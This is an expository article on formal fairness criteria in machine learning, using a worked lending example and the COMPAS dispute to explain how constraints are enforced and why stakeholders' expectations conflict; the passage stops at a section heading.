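# Fairness constraints and stakeholder expectations: can formal criteria express what people mean by fair?

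## What is a fairness constraint, and what does it have to do with value alignment?

A fairness constraint is a mathematical condition that a learning algorithm has to satisfy while it learns to make accurate decisions about people. A bank might require, for example, that its loan model approve creditworthy men and creditworthy women at the same rate, and might accept a slightly less accurate model in exchange. The condition stands in for people's expectation that the bank treat them fairly. Computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and the people subject to such models' decisions still disagree about how well it represents that expectation.

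*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) catalogues definitions of fairness and the assumptions behind them. It reports that companies widely use predictive models in lending, hiring and online advertising, and that public agencies have adopted them for decisions about pretrial detention, child protection and welfare eligibility. The question of what counts as fair is older than these models, and psychometricians have argued since the 1960s about when an educational test is fair to the different groups who take it.

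### Six criteria and one lender

The simplest system of this kind is a classifier, a rule that takes the recorded facts about a person and returns one of two answers. Let a lender's classifier return "approve" or "refuse", with approval as the positive decision. Each applicant, for their part, either would repay the loan or would not, so there are four possible results. An approved applicant who would repay is a true positive, and an approved applicant who would default is a false positive. Among the refused, those who would have repaid are false negatives and those who would have defaulted are true negatives. (Many credit models predict default instead, in which case "positive" means the bad outcome and all four labels flip. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in the textbook chapter *Classification*, warn that this is a frequent source of confusion. Here the positive outcome is always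 repayment.)

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for loans. Fifty people in A and 30 in B would repay, so the share who would repay, called the base rate, is 50% in A and 30% in B. The lender's predictions are imperfect but equally accurate in both groups: it approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved (true positives) | 40 | 24 |
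| Would repay, refused (false negatives) | 10 | 6 |
| Would default, approved (false positives) | 10 | 14 |
| Would default, refused (true negatives) | 40 | 56 |
| All approvals | 50 | 38 |

Whether this lender is fair depends on which of these numbers we compare. In the formulas below, $Y=1$ means the applicant would repay, $\hat Y=1$ means the lender approves, and $G$ is the applicant's group.

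Demographic parity holds when each group receives approvals at the same rate:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid G=A)=P(\hat Y=1\mid G=B)$$

The lender fails because it approves 50% of one group and 38% of the other. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections to this criterion. First, it permits a lender to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match. Second, it can rule out perfect prediction. Only 30 people in B would repay, so raising B to 50 approvals would mean approving at least 20 people who would default, however good the lender's forecasts were.

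Hardt and his co-authors proposed two criteria of their own, which take the true outcome into account. Equal opportunity holds when people who would repay have the same chance of approval in each group, which is to say that the true positive rates are equal:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1, G=A)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1, G=B)$$

Equalized odds adds the same condition for people who would not repay, so that the false positive rates match as well:

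$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y, G=A)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y, G=B),\quad y\in\{0,1\}$$

The lender satisfies both, with 80% and 80%, then 20% and 20%. A lender with perfect foresight would satisfy them too.

Predictive parity turns the question around and starts from the approved. It holds when the same share of approved people in each group would in fact repay:

$$P(Y=1\mid \hat Y=1, G=A)=P(Y=1\mid \hat Y=1, G=B)$$

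The lender fails this criterion too. In group A, 40 of the 50 approved applicants repay (80%), compared with 24 of 38 in group B (63%). The lender was equally careful with both groups, approving a fifth of the people in each who would default. But there were 50 such people in A and 70 in B, so it approved 10 of them in A and 14 in B.

Many systems produce a risk score before anyone makes a yes-or-no decision, and calibration within groups applies to the score. Writing $S$ for the score, it holds when

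$$P(Y=1\mid S=s, G=g)=s \quad\text{for every score } s \text{ and group } g$$

Within each group, 80% of the people with a score of 0.8 should repay. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) uses this version of the criterion. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a weaker one, in which the share who repay has to be equal across groups but need not equal the score. Suppose the lender had written 0.8 on every approved file and 0.2 on every refused one. Both scores would be exactly right in A but too high in B, where the true shares would be 63% and about 10%. A loan officer who knew this would have reason to trust a 0.8 from B less than a 0.8 from A, which is the main argument Kleinberg et al. give for the criterion.

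The last of the six compares persons and leaves groups aside. Individual fairness, as Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, define it, holds when for every pair of applicants $x$ and $y$

$$D(M(x), M(y))\le d(x,y)$$

$M(x)$ is the lottery over approval and refusal that the lender gives applicant $x$, $D$ measures how far two such lotteries differ, and $d$ measures how different the two people are for the purposes of the task. With the simplest choice of $D$, two applicants at a distance of 0.05 may have chances of approval that differ by at most five percentage points. We cannot tell from the counts in the table whether the lender meets this condition, because they don't record how similar the applicants are. What the condition requires depends on $d$. Dwork and her co-authors imagined that a regulator would impose $d$ or a civil rights organisation would propose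 it, and that it would be public and subject to continual revision. They conceded that justifying access to such a measure is among the hardest parts of their framework.

The same 88 approvals are fair by equal opportunity and equalized odds but unfair by demographic parity, predictive parity and, with those scores, calibration. The lender could not meet all five criteria through effort alone, because some of them are incompatible when base rates are unequal, except in special cases.

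### From criterion to constraint

An auditor can use any of these criteria as a test after the fact. A criterion becomes a constraint when a developer writes it into the search for the model itself. Ordinary training minimises a loss $\ell$, a number that expresses how costly each kind of mistake is. Constrained training minimises the same loss among only those models that meet the condition. For demographic parity:

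$$\min\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(\hat Y,Y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bigl|P(\hat Y=1\mid G=A)-P(\hat Y=1\mid G=B)\bigr|\le\varepsilon$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap that the constraint allows. The lender's approval rates differ by 12 percentage points, so the lender passes at a tolerance of 15 points and fails at 10. Some researchers instead measure the gap as a ratio of the two rates and require at least 80%, a floor they relate to a rule of thumb in American discrimination law. B's approval rate is 76% of A's, so the lender narrowly fails on that measure.

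A fairness constraint guarantees little by itself. For example, a lender that refuses everybody satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds and individual fairness. Only minimizing the loss makes the model useful, so the result is always a compromise between the operator's objective and the constraint. Developers can impose the constraint on the training data, during training or on the finished model's outputs.

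### The two halves of value alignment

Value alignment is the task of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) divides this task into two parts. The technical part is how to encode values in a system so that it reliably does what it ought to do. The normative part is which values to encode, and who has the right to choose them. In the lender's case, finding the most accurate classifier whose true positive rates differ by less than two points is a technical problem, while deciding whether true positive rates are the right thing to equalise is a normative one.

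Fairness is a clear case of the value alignment problem. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) discuss language software that learned gender stereotypes about jobs, and facial analysis and healthcare tools that worked worse for women and non-white people. They call these failures "social value misalignment", meaning that the systems do not do what society wants of them. They also observe that most technical work on alignment deals with one person instructing one agent, whereas a lender's model involves an operator, thousands of applicants and the wider public.

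Gabriel doubts that engineers can solve the technical part of alignment first and load whatever values people settle on later, a view he calls the "simple thesis", because the methods used to build a system may limit the values it can carry. Systems that maximise a reward fit most easily with moral theories that also maximise something, such as total happiness. They fit badly with rights, which rule out doing certain things to a person whatever the total. He suggests that constrained optimisation is perhaps the most promising way to handle rights, but names two drawbacks. Somebody must specify the constraint completely in advance, and the system tends to respect it only approximately. Fairness constraints have both drawbacks, since somebody must choose the formula and $\varepsilon$ allows it to be met only approximately. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that demographic parity is popular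 partly because it is often the easiest criterion to handle mathematically. This is a small piece of evidence against the simple thesis, because it shows a normative choice being made partly for technical reasons.

Gabriel also denies that data could make the choice. Records of past decisions show what people did, which may have been wrong, so a bank's archive can't establish whom it should have approved. He proposes looking for fair processes through which people with different moral beliefs could choose principles together. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, objects that labelling one part of the problem "normative" doesn't provide a method for deciding which values should prevail. He would rather ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what tradeoffs, which makes alignment a matter of governance.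 His objection is reasonable, but distinguishing the technical part from the normative part is still useful for fairness constraints, because solving the first can leave the second unsolved. A model can meet equalized odds to the third decimal place while applicants think equalized odds was the wrong target, and better engineering won't address their disagreement.

### From expectation to decision

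Four steps separate what an applicant expects from what happens to them. Somebody translates the expectation into a criterion. A developer turns the criterion into a constraint by specifying groups and a tolerance. An algorithm finds a model that satisfies the constraint on a dataset. Then an institution uses the model. Part of the original expectation can be lost at any step.

A loan applicant may expect the bank to judge her on whether she would repay. Equal opportunity seems to capture this expectation well, but applying it depends on how the bank measures who would repay. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, borrow a distinction from the social sciences between a construct, which nobody can observe directly, and its operationalisation, the measurable thing that researchers use in its place. Creditworthiness is a construct, and a repayment record at formal banks is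 one operationalisation of it. Mitchell et al. point out that such a record can undercount the loans repaid by immigrant communities whose members lent to one another informally. An applicant from such a community who has repaid every debt may appear in the data with no credit history. An equal opportunity constraint would then fail to protect her, because it protects only the people whom the data record as good borrowers.

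The same gap affects how one reads the base rates. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) describe two worldviews in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*. In the first, "what you see is what you get", the data closely reflect the underlying trait, so the difference between 50% and 30% is a fact about the borrowers, and unequal approvals may follow from it. In the second, "we're all equal", the groups do not differ in the underlying trait and structural bias produces the difference in the data, which makes demographic parity look like a correction. They argue that virtually every method for fair algorithms relies on assumptions of this kind without stating them. The 20-point difference might also be real and still result from past injustice, a possibility that more careful measurement would not remove.

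Fairness is itself a construct, and Jacobs and Wallach call it "essentially contested", meaning that people hold different and sometimes conflicting ideas of what it is. They separate disputes about how to measure one agreed idea from disputes about which idea is right. They think it a mistake to conduct the second kind, which are disputes about values, in mathematics that the people most affected have trouble following. People also have expectations about procedure, which the group criteria cannot express. An applicant may want the bank to ignore her postcode, or to hear her explanation of a missed payment. Hardt et al. describe the group criteria as "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint statistics of outcome, decision and group. Two lenders with identical joint statistics therefore pass or fail together, even if only one of them used the postcode.

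In the second step, turning the criterion into a constraint, the developer fixes which groups are compared. Suppose the 30 people in B who would repay are 15 men and 15 women, and all 15 men but only 9 of the women are approved. The true positive rate for B is still 80%, so the constraint still holds, but creditworthy women in B get loans 60% of the time. Mitchell et al. trace this worry to the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who analysed failed lawsuits in which Black women could show neither sex discrimination (white women were unaffected) nor race discrimination. A developer can add combined groups, such as women in B, to the constraint, but only if someone thinks to include them.

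The third step also has a data problem, because the lender sees repayment only from people to whom it lends. It approves 88 of the 200 applicants and learns how those loans turn out. It learns nothing about the other 112, 16 of whom would have repaid. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. The lender can compute its approval rates and repayment rates from its own books, and both show a gap. It cannot compute its true and false positive rates without knowing what the refused applicants would have done, so it cannot directly check the criteria it actually satisfies. It could assume that refused applicants resemble approved ones with similar files, or that everybody it refused would have defaulted, but Mitchell and her co-authors warn that models can extrapolate badly to unfamiliar cases and think the second sort of assumption unlikely to hold.

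A model's output is often just one input to a decision. If loan officers overrule the model and turn away a quarter of the creditworthy applicants it approved in B, the true positive rate there falls from 80% to 60%, but the model still passes when tested by itself. For this reason, Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung (2020) argue in *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems* that researchers should assess the whole arrangement of people and software instead of a single artefact. That arrangement includes people the model never assesses, such as those whom discriminatory pre-screening kept from applying. It also includes the available decisions. A constraint can equalise approval and refusal rates even if lenders never offered a longer loan at lower interest, which might have suited many of the refused applicants. Equal error rates also do not guarantee equal harm. Wrongly refusing someone a loan for a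 degree does more harm than wrongly refusing a loan for a holiday home, but the constraint counts each as one false negative.

### Whose expectations

The stakeholders of a lending model include its applicants (the decision subjects), the bank, its developers and loan officers, the regulator, and the public, which has an interest in who gets credit. Recent research focuses mostly on people who are subject to AI-driven decisions and have no training in AI, whom *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) calls affected individuals.

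Stakeholders' expectations conflict partly because they care about different figures in the table. A person in B who would repay cares about the true positive rate, and on that measure B is not disadvantaged. The bank's risk department sees that 63% of approved loans were repaid in B and 80% in the other group, and may conclude that the model is too lenient with B. A community organisation sees that B received 38 loans and the other group 50, and may conclude that the model is too harsh. None of them has made an arithmetical error, and none need be acting in bad faith. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) gives a similar example from healthcare. It matches providers with a criterion about individuals, public health officials with equal outcomes across intersecting groups, and patient advocates with equal opportunity across those groups. Each choice led to a different model,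 with accuracy between 82% and 86%.

People in the same position also disagree. In *I think this is fair* (2025), a study of a credit-rating scenario, 26 participants with no AI expertise tended to set strict tolerances, but not the same ones. Stakeholders also differ in their power to act on a disagreement. The bank can quickly retrain its model, but a refused applicant cannot see the table. The applicant is in much the same position as the communities most affected by predictive policing, who LaCroix observes have the least access to correcting the system.

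## How does a learning algorithm enforce a fairness constraint?

Suppose the lender's stakeholders have agreed on a criterion, a list of groups and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The lender must then solve the constrained training problem from the previous section by finding the model that makes the fewest errors while keeping the gap between groups within $\varepsilon$.

Ordinary learning algorithms cannot enforce a fairness constraint directly. They add up penalties for mistakes on individual applicants, but a gap between groups depends on all the decisions together. Developers work around this by adjusting the data, the training process or the finished model.

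### Before training: reweighting the data

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, start from the records. They want a dataset in which knowing a person's group tells you nothing about the outcome, and they get it by giving each person a weight:

$$W(g,y)=\frac{P(G=g)\,P(Y=y)}{P(G=g,\,Y=y)}$$

The numerator is the share that a combination of group and outcome would have if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is its actual share. Half of the lender's 200 applicants are in A, and 80 of the 200 would repay, so if group and repayment were unrelated, $0.5\times0.4=20\%$ of applicants would be repayers from A. The actual share is 25%, so each repayer from A gets a weight of $20/25=0.8$.

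| | People | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, would repay | 50 | 0.80 | 40 |
| A, would default | 50 | 1.20 | 60 |
| B, would repay | 30 | 1.33 | 40 |
| B, would default | 70 | 0.86 | 60 |

After weighting, both groups have a base rate of 40%. The lender then trains as usual, except that wrongly refusing a repayer from B now counts as 1.33 mistakes and wrongly refusing one from A as 0.8. For algorithms that cannot handle weights, Kamiran and Calders duplicate some records and drop others in the same proportions. They also describe a more intrusive method, massaging, which changes the recorded outcomes. In the lender's case, it would relabel ten of B's defaulters as repayers and ten of A's repayers as defaulters, choosing the people closest to the borderline. The city of Amsterdam later applied reweighting, which leaves every label unchanged, to a welfare model.

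Deleting the group column may not remove the gap between groups, because other columns often carry the same information. When Kamiran and Calders removed sex from American census data, the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to have high incomes barely changed, from 16.5 to 16.7 percentage points. In Dutch census data, the gap fell from 35 points to 18, which is still large.

Reweighting guarantees a property of the training data, but not of the model's decisions. Kamiran and Calders claim only that a classifier trained on such data is "likely" to discriminate less. If one field in the lender's files predicted repayment perfectly, a model using that field would make no mistakes, so it would be the best model under any weights. It would approve 50% of A and 30% of B with or without the weights. Reweighting also has no tolerance setting, so a lender can't use it to require a gap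 of at most ten percentage points.

### During training: putting a price on the gap

In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) constrain the decisions themselves. Their method is called a reduction because it turns the constrained problem into a series of ordinary ones that existing algorithms can solve.

The first step is to replace the hard limit on the gap with a price. Let $\mathrm{err}(h)$ be the share of applicants whom model $h$ misjudges, $\Delta(h)$ the approval rate in A minus the approval rate in B, and $\lambda\ge0$ the price. The resulting expression is called a Lagrangian:

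$$L(h,\lambda)=\mathrm{err}(h)+\lambda\,\bigl(\Delta(h)-\varepsilon\bigr)$$

(This is a simplified version for a gap in A's favour. The general method has a separate weight for each side of each group's constraint.) One more mistake raises the error by 1/200, and one more approval in A raises the gap by 1/100. If each mistake carries a penalty of 1, the weight $\lambda$ on the gap therefore adds $2\lambda$ to the penalty for approving anyone in A and subtracts $2\lambda$ from the penalty for approving anyone in B. This turns the condition on groups into penalties on individual applicants, which ordinary algorithms can handle.

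The second step is to find the right weight for the penalty on the gap. Agarwal and colleagues set this up as a game between two players. One player trains the model that minimizes error plus the penalty at the current weight. The other raises the weight when the gap exceeds the tolerance and lowers it when the gap is below the tolerance.

Suppose the lender from before has a tolerance of ten points, and the learner can use only the applicant's group and the original model's yes or no. With the penalty $\lambda$ at zero, the learner returns the original model, whose gap of 12 points exceeds the tolerance, so $\lambda$ rises. Of the people in A whom the original model approves, 80% would repay. Approving one of them has an expected loss of $0.2+2\lambda$, and refusing has an expected loss of 0.8. The learner therefore keeps returning the original model until $\lambda$ passes 0.3, when it refuses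 everybody in A. The gap is now 38 points in B's favour, so $\lambda$ falls and the learner goes back to the original model.

Play continues back and forth around 0.3. A mixture of the two models solves the problem, though neither does alone. If the lender uses the original model with probability 96% and the refuse-all-of-A model with probability 4%, it approves 48% of A and 38% of B, a gap of exactly ten points. The error rises from 20% to 20.6%. The method returns this kind of mixture, called a randomised classifier, by averaging over all the models that the learner produced during the game. With finer scores, the models would differ mainly over borderline applicants, so the randomisation would be less crude than in this example.

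The mixture closes the gap by refusing two more people in A, on average, without approving any more in B. It does this because 90% of the people the original model refused in B would default, so approving them would cause more errors than refusing people in A. The optimisation problem has no term for who should bear the adjustment.

For institutions that don't want randomness in their decisions, Agarwal and colleagues suggest trying a grid of penalty weights and keeping the single model with the best compromise between accuracy and fairness. This works for two groups, but with four groups the grid needs three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, which they consider too much computation to be practical. The method also can't enforce calibration or predictive parity, because these criteria concern the people who received a given score or decision, and that set of people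 changes whenever the model does.

The guarantee is much stronger than for reweighting. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the classifier's error is close to the lowest that any mixture satisfying the constraint could achieve. Its gap may exceed the tolerance by a margin that typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of people in the group. For equalized odds, the margin depends on the number of people in the group with each outcome, so the guarantee for B's repayers is based on 30 records out of 200. The proof also assumes that the learner finds the model with the lowest weighted error in every round, which real learning algorithms often only approximate.

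They tested the reductions method on datasets about income, reoffending, bar exams and occupations. Almost every approach they tried removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch occupation data, where errors rose the most. Reweighting often left a substantial disparity. The reductions method matched or beat the alternatives, and it requires data on people's groups only during training. They said that how to proceed when nobody has recorded the groups was an open problem.

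### After training: moving the thresholds

Hardt and colleagues leave the trained model unchanged and adjust how the lender turns the model's scores into decisions. A lender normally approves everyone who scores above some threshold. Lowering the threshold lets in more people who would repay but also more who would default, so each group has a curve showing its true and false positive rates at every possible threshold. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate for both groups, which the lender can achieve by setting a separate threshold for each.

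Equalized odds is harder to enforce because both the true positive rate and the false positive rate have to match across groups, and the groups' ROC curves may meet only where the lender approves everyone or no one. Hardt and colleagues solve this by using two thresholds within a group. The lender approves everyone above the upper threshold, refuses everyone below the lower one, and approves those in between at random with a set probability.

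The original lender already satisfies equalized odds, so consider another one whose model is less accurate in B. Its true and false positive rates are 80% and 20% in A, and 70% and 30% in B. If it has only the model's yes or no to work with, it can't bring B up to A's level. But it can bring A down to B's level by reversing one in six of its decisions in A at random:

$$\tfrac56\times80\%+\tfrac16\times20\%=70\%,\qquad \tfrac56\times20\%+\tfrac16\times80\%=30\%$$

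The lender now satisfies equalized odds exactly, and its decisions about people in B have not changed. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) uses this threshold method as its running example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this arrangement because the lender loses money when its predictions for any group are poor, which gives it a reason to collect better data on that group. This is plausible, but creditworthy people in A also lose out when the coin goes against them. None of them can point to a violated condition, because the constraint governs only the average for the group, as it does in all three methods.

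To see how much profit the thresholds cost, they used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and imagined a lender that profits whenever an applicant's risk of default is below 18%. With one threshold for all four racial groups, the lender earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, but creditworthy black applicants were much less likely to qualify than creditworthy white or Asian applicants. The lender earned 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity.

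Adjusting thresholds gives the best result of any method that uses only the score and the group. If the score is close to the best possible prediction, no other method can do much better. But the proof assumes that the error rates in each group are known exactly. The lender also has to know each applicant's group when deciding. In the comparison by Agarwal and colleagues, this method reduced the gap until it was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it sometimes made more errors than the reductions method did at a similar gap.

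### Groups that nobody listed

All three methods protect the groups that somebody has named. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, show how little this may imply about combinations of those groups. Suppose A and B each contain 50 men and 50 women, and the lender approves the following numbers:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10 | 34 | 44 |
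| Group B | 34 | 10 | 44 |
| Total | 44 | 44 | 88 |

Demographic parity holds between A and B, and between men and women, since every rate is 44%. Yet the lender approves 20% of the women in B and 68% of the women in A. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. An algorithm that searches for the most accurate model under the listed constraints may produce such a pattern without anyone intending it. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites experiments in which reweighting and post-processing frequently satisfied the constraint on single groups but substantially violated it on their intersections.

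A lender could list every combination, but 18 yes-or-no attributes already define 262,144 of them. Nor can it demand equality for every conceivable set of people, because any imperfect model is unfair to the set of people it misjudged. Kearns and colleagues therefore require fairness for every subgroup that a simple rule over the protected attributes can define. For demographic parity, a subgroup $g$ passes if

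$$P(g)\times\bigl|P(\hat Y=1)-P(\hat Y=1\mid g)\bigr|\le\gamma$$

so that its gap from the overall approval rate counts in proportion to its size. The women in B are a quarter of the applicants and 24 points below average, which gives 0.06, so they fail at $\gamma=0.05$. Weighting by size avoids false alarms from tiny samples, but it protects small minorities weakly. A subgroup with 1% of the applicants could be 50 points below average and score only 0.005.

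Checking this condition is difficult even for a finished model. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a mistreated subgroup is equivalent to predicting the model's decisions from the protected attributes alone. In the table, guessing "approved" for women in A and men in B, and "refused" for everyone else, is right for 148 of the 200 applicants. Guessing "refused" for everybody is right for only 112, and the difference reveals the pattern. Under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no fast algorithm can always make such predictions, but common learning methods often do well in practice.

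Kearns and colleagues train a fair model with a game like that of Agarwal and colleagues, in which an Auditor looks for the worst-treated subgroup in each round and the Learner responds. They tested it on data about 1,994 American communities, predicting which had high rates of violent crime, with 18 protected attributes that mostly described racial composition. Always predicting "low crime" would have been wrong 30% of the time. The game produced a range of models, from one with 21% error and no measured unfairness to one with 12% error and unfairness of 0.025 on the $\gamma$ scale. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because they measured both error and unfairness on the training data, and their Auditor was a heuristic that could have missed a worse-treated subgroup.

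### Guarantees for people outside the data

A model can also satisfy a constraint on the training data and break it on the next thousand applicants, simply by chance. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, ask for an algorithm that limits how often this happens. Let $D$ be the training data, $a(D)$ the model that algorithm $a$ produces from it, and $g$ a measure of unfairness that is positive when the model breaks the constraint, such as the true gap minus the tolerance. The requirement is

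$$\Pr\bigl(g(a(D))\le 0\bigr)\ge 1-\delta$$

If the lender repeated the whole process many times with $\delta=0.05$, collecting fresh data each time, at most 5% of the runs would return a model that breaks the constraint. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms with this property Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels.

Some learning algorithms split the data in two. They use one part to choose a candidate model that looks accurate and likely to pass the fairness test. Then they test the candidate on the other part and calculate how large the true gap between groups could plausibly be. If the whole plausible range lies within the tolerance, they return the model. Otherwise they return "no solution found".

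That second answer can be common with small samples. Suppose the lender sets aside 100 applicants from each group to test the gap in approval rates. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the statistical tools that Thomas and colleagues use, then puts the true gap within about 19 points of the measured one at 95% confidence. Even a measured gap of zero would not establish that the true gap is within ten points. With 1,000 applicants from each group, the margin is about six points. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier version of the work, says that strict algorithms of this kind tend to need too much data to be practical. It recommends "quasi-Seldonian" algorithms, which need less data but give only approximate guarantees, because they rely on approximations such as assuming that averages follow a bell curve.

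Thomas and colleagues tested both kinds on the records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting university grades from entrance exams. Three standard algorithms predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. According to UMass' *AI Safety*, a web page about the research, the difference was about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. The new algorithms kept the difference within the chosen tolerance of 0.05. In a second experiment, the algorithms predicted whether a student's average would exceed 3.0 under five fairness criteria. Only the new algorithms reliably enforced all five. Fairlearn, the software that implements the reductions method, violated at least one.

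They conclude that earlier methods give no probabilistic guarantee of acceptable fairness on unseen data. This slightly understates the result of Agarwal and colleagues, who prove that large violations are improbable. But their bound allows the gap to exceed the tolerance by a margin the user cannot easily calculate, and their algorithm always returns a model. An institution that has promised the public a specific tolerance would be better served by an algorithm that can return no model.

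Users of a Seldonian algorithm can enter their own formula, such as a requirement that false negative rates for men and women differ by at most 0.1. They still have to know which formula to enter. Other researchers address this problem by learning the constraint from people's judgements.

### When the population changes

Even a high-probability guarantee assumes that future applicants come from the same population as the training data. Lenders cannot count on this, because a recession or a move into a new market can change that population. Whether the model still satisfies the constraint then depends on what changed and which criterion the lender chose.

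*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that when base rates change within groups, equalized odds carries over exactly to the new population, while other criteria can drift even though the model stays the same. For example, the original lender approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups, so its approval rate in a group is 20% plus 0.6 times the base rate. Suppose a recession lowers the base rate from 50% to 45% in A and from 30% to 15% in B. The approval rates become 47% and 29%, and the gap grows from 12 points to 18. The share of approved people in B who repay falls from 63% to 41%. The true and false positive rates remain at 80% and 20% in both groups, so equalized odds still holds.

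The proof relies on the strong assumption that, in the lender's files, people who repay after the recession look like those who repaid before it, and people who default after it look like those who defaulted before. If people with long employment records start to default because their employers close, the false positive rate will rise, possibly more in one group than in the other.

The mix of applicants can also change. If B becomes a larger share of all applicants but its members are otherwise the same, a fixed model keeps its rates within each group. Those rates can change if the mix within a group changes. The lender in the earlier example approved all of B's creditworthy men and 60% of its creditworthy women, who were equal in number, so B's true positive rate was 80%. If women became four fifths of B's creditworthy applicants, the rate would fall to 68%, and an equal opportunity constraint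 that once held would fail.

One response is to train for such changes in advance. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) observes that earlier methods either assume a fixed population or need to know the new one beforehand. It proposes training a classifier whose behaviour stays stable as the composition of the protected groups varies. Evaluations of such methods can also mislead. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) finds that a poor correction for changed group shares distorts the comparison between models with and without fairness constraints.

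Another response is to audit for the worst case. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) calculates the largest unfairness that a model could show on any population within a set distance of the observed data. In one experiment, it trained a classifier on 1,000 records from a home-equity credit dataset and compared the unfairness on those records with that on the full dataset, repeating this 10,000 times. The worst-case figure usually exceeded the full-dataset figure, as a cautious estimate should. However, the experiment tests robustness to an unlucky sample, and a recession could shift the population much further than the small distance it allowed.

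No such calculation applies when a model is moved to an entirely different setting. Fairlearn's user guide, *Fairness in Machine Learning*, gives the example of an employer who takes a model built to screen applicants for nursing jobs and reuses it for jobs in information technology, where both the skills and the proportion of women differ. The developer would then have to choose the groups and the criterion again, not just retrain the model.

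A lender that cannot predict the change can still keep measuring after deployment, although selective labels make error rates much harder to monitor than approval rates. The lender will therefore notice if a recession breaks demographic parity, but it may be unable to tell whether equalized odds still holds, even though equalized odds is more likely to hold when base rates change.

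## Can a system satisfy several fairness criteria at once?

The methods in the previous section enforce whichever criterion the developer picks, but an institution whose stakeholders want different things might hope to enforce several at once. In 2016, a dispute over a tool used in American courts led several research teams to study whether this is possible, and they proved that it usually isn't when base rates differ between groups.

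### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters at the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed there in 2013 and 2014. They counted a defendant as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, and treated any score of 5 or more as "higher risk". Unlike in the lending example, a positive prediction here is the bad outcome, so a false positive is a defendant whom COMPAS rated as higher risk but who did not reoffend.

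| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, rated higher risk (true positives) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, rated low risk (false negatives) | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, rated higher risk (false positives) | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, rated low risk (true negatives) | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 48% of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28% of black defendants. The reporters concluded that the tool was biased against black people.

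Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, judged the tool's fairness by how many of the defendants rated higher-risk went on to reoffend. Among those defendants, 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants did. Because these rates were similar, the company considered the rating unbiased.

The reporters and the company expected different things of a fair tool. A judge, who sees the score but not whether the defendant will reoffend, expects a given score to mean the same thing whoever receives it. A defendant who will not reoffend expects the same chance of a low rating as anyone else who will not. In its reply to the company, ProPublica cited the statistician Andrew Gelman, who thought such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019), in *This Thing Called Fairness*, attribute part of the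 rancour to people using the same word for different concepts without making clear how they were assessing fairness. Clearer language would have shortened the argument, but someone who understood both expectations could still have wanted COMPAS to meet both.

The reporters' method did not create the gap in error rates. Chouldechova still found a large gap when she raised the cutoff for "higher risk", which some critics thought the reporters had set too low. Even after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, black defendants who did not reoffend had 1.7 times the odds of a higher-risk rating. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later identified a mistake in how the dataset was built, which had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false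 negative rates.

COMPAS also failed Northpointe's own standard when women were compared with men. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reports that women in Broward County with a score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but ProPublica found that the county did not use it.

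### Why the rates cannot all match

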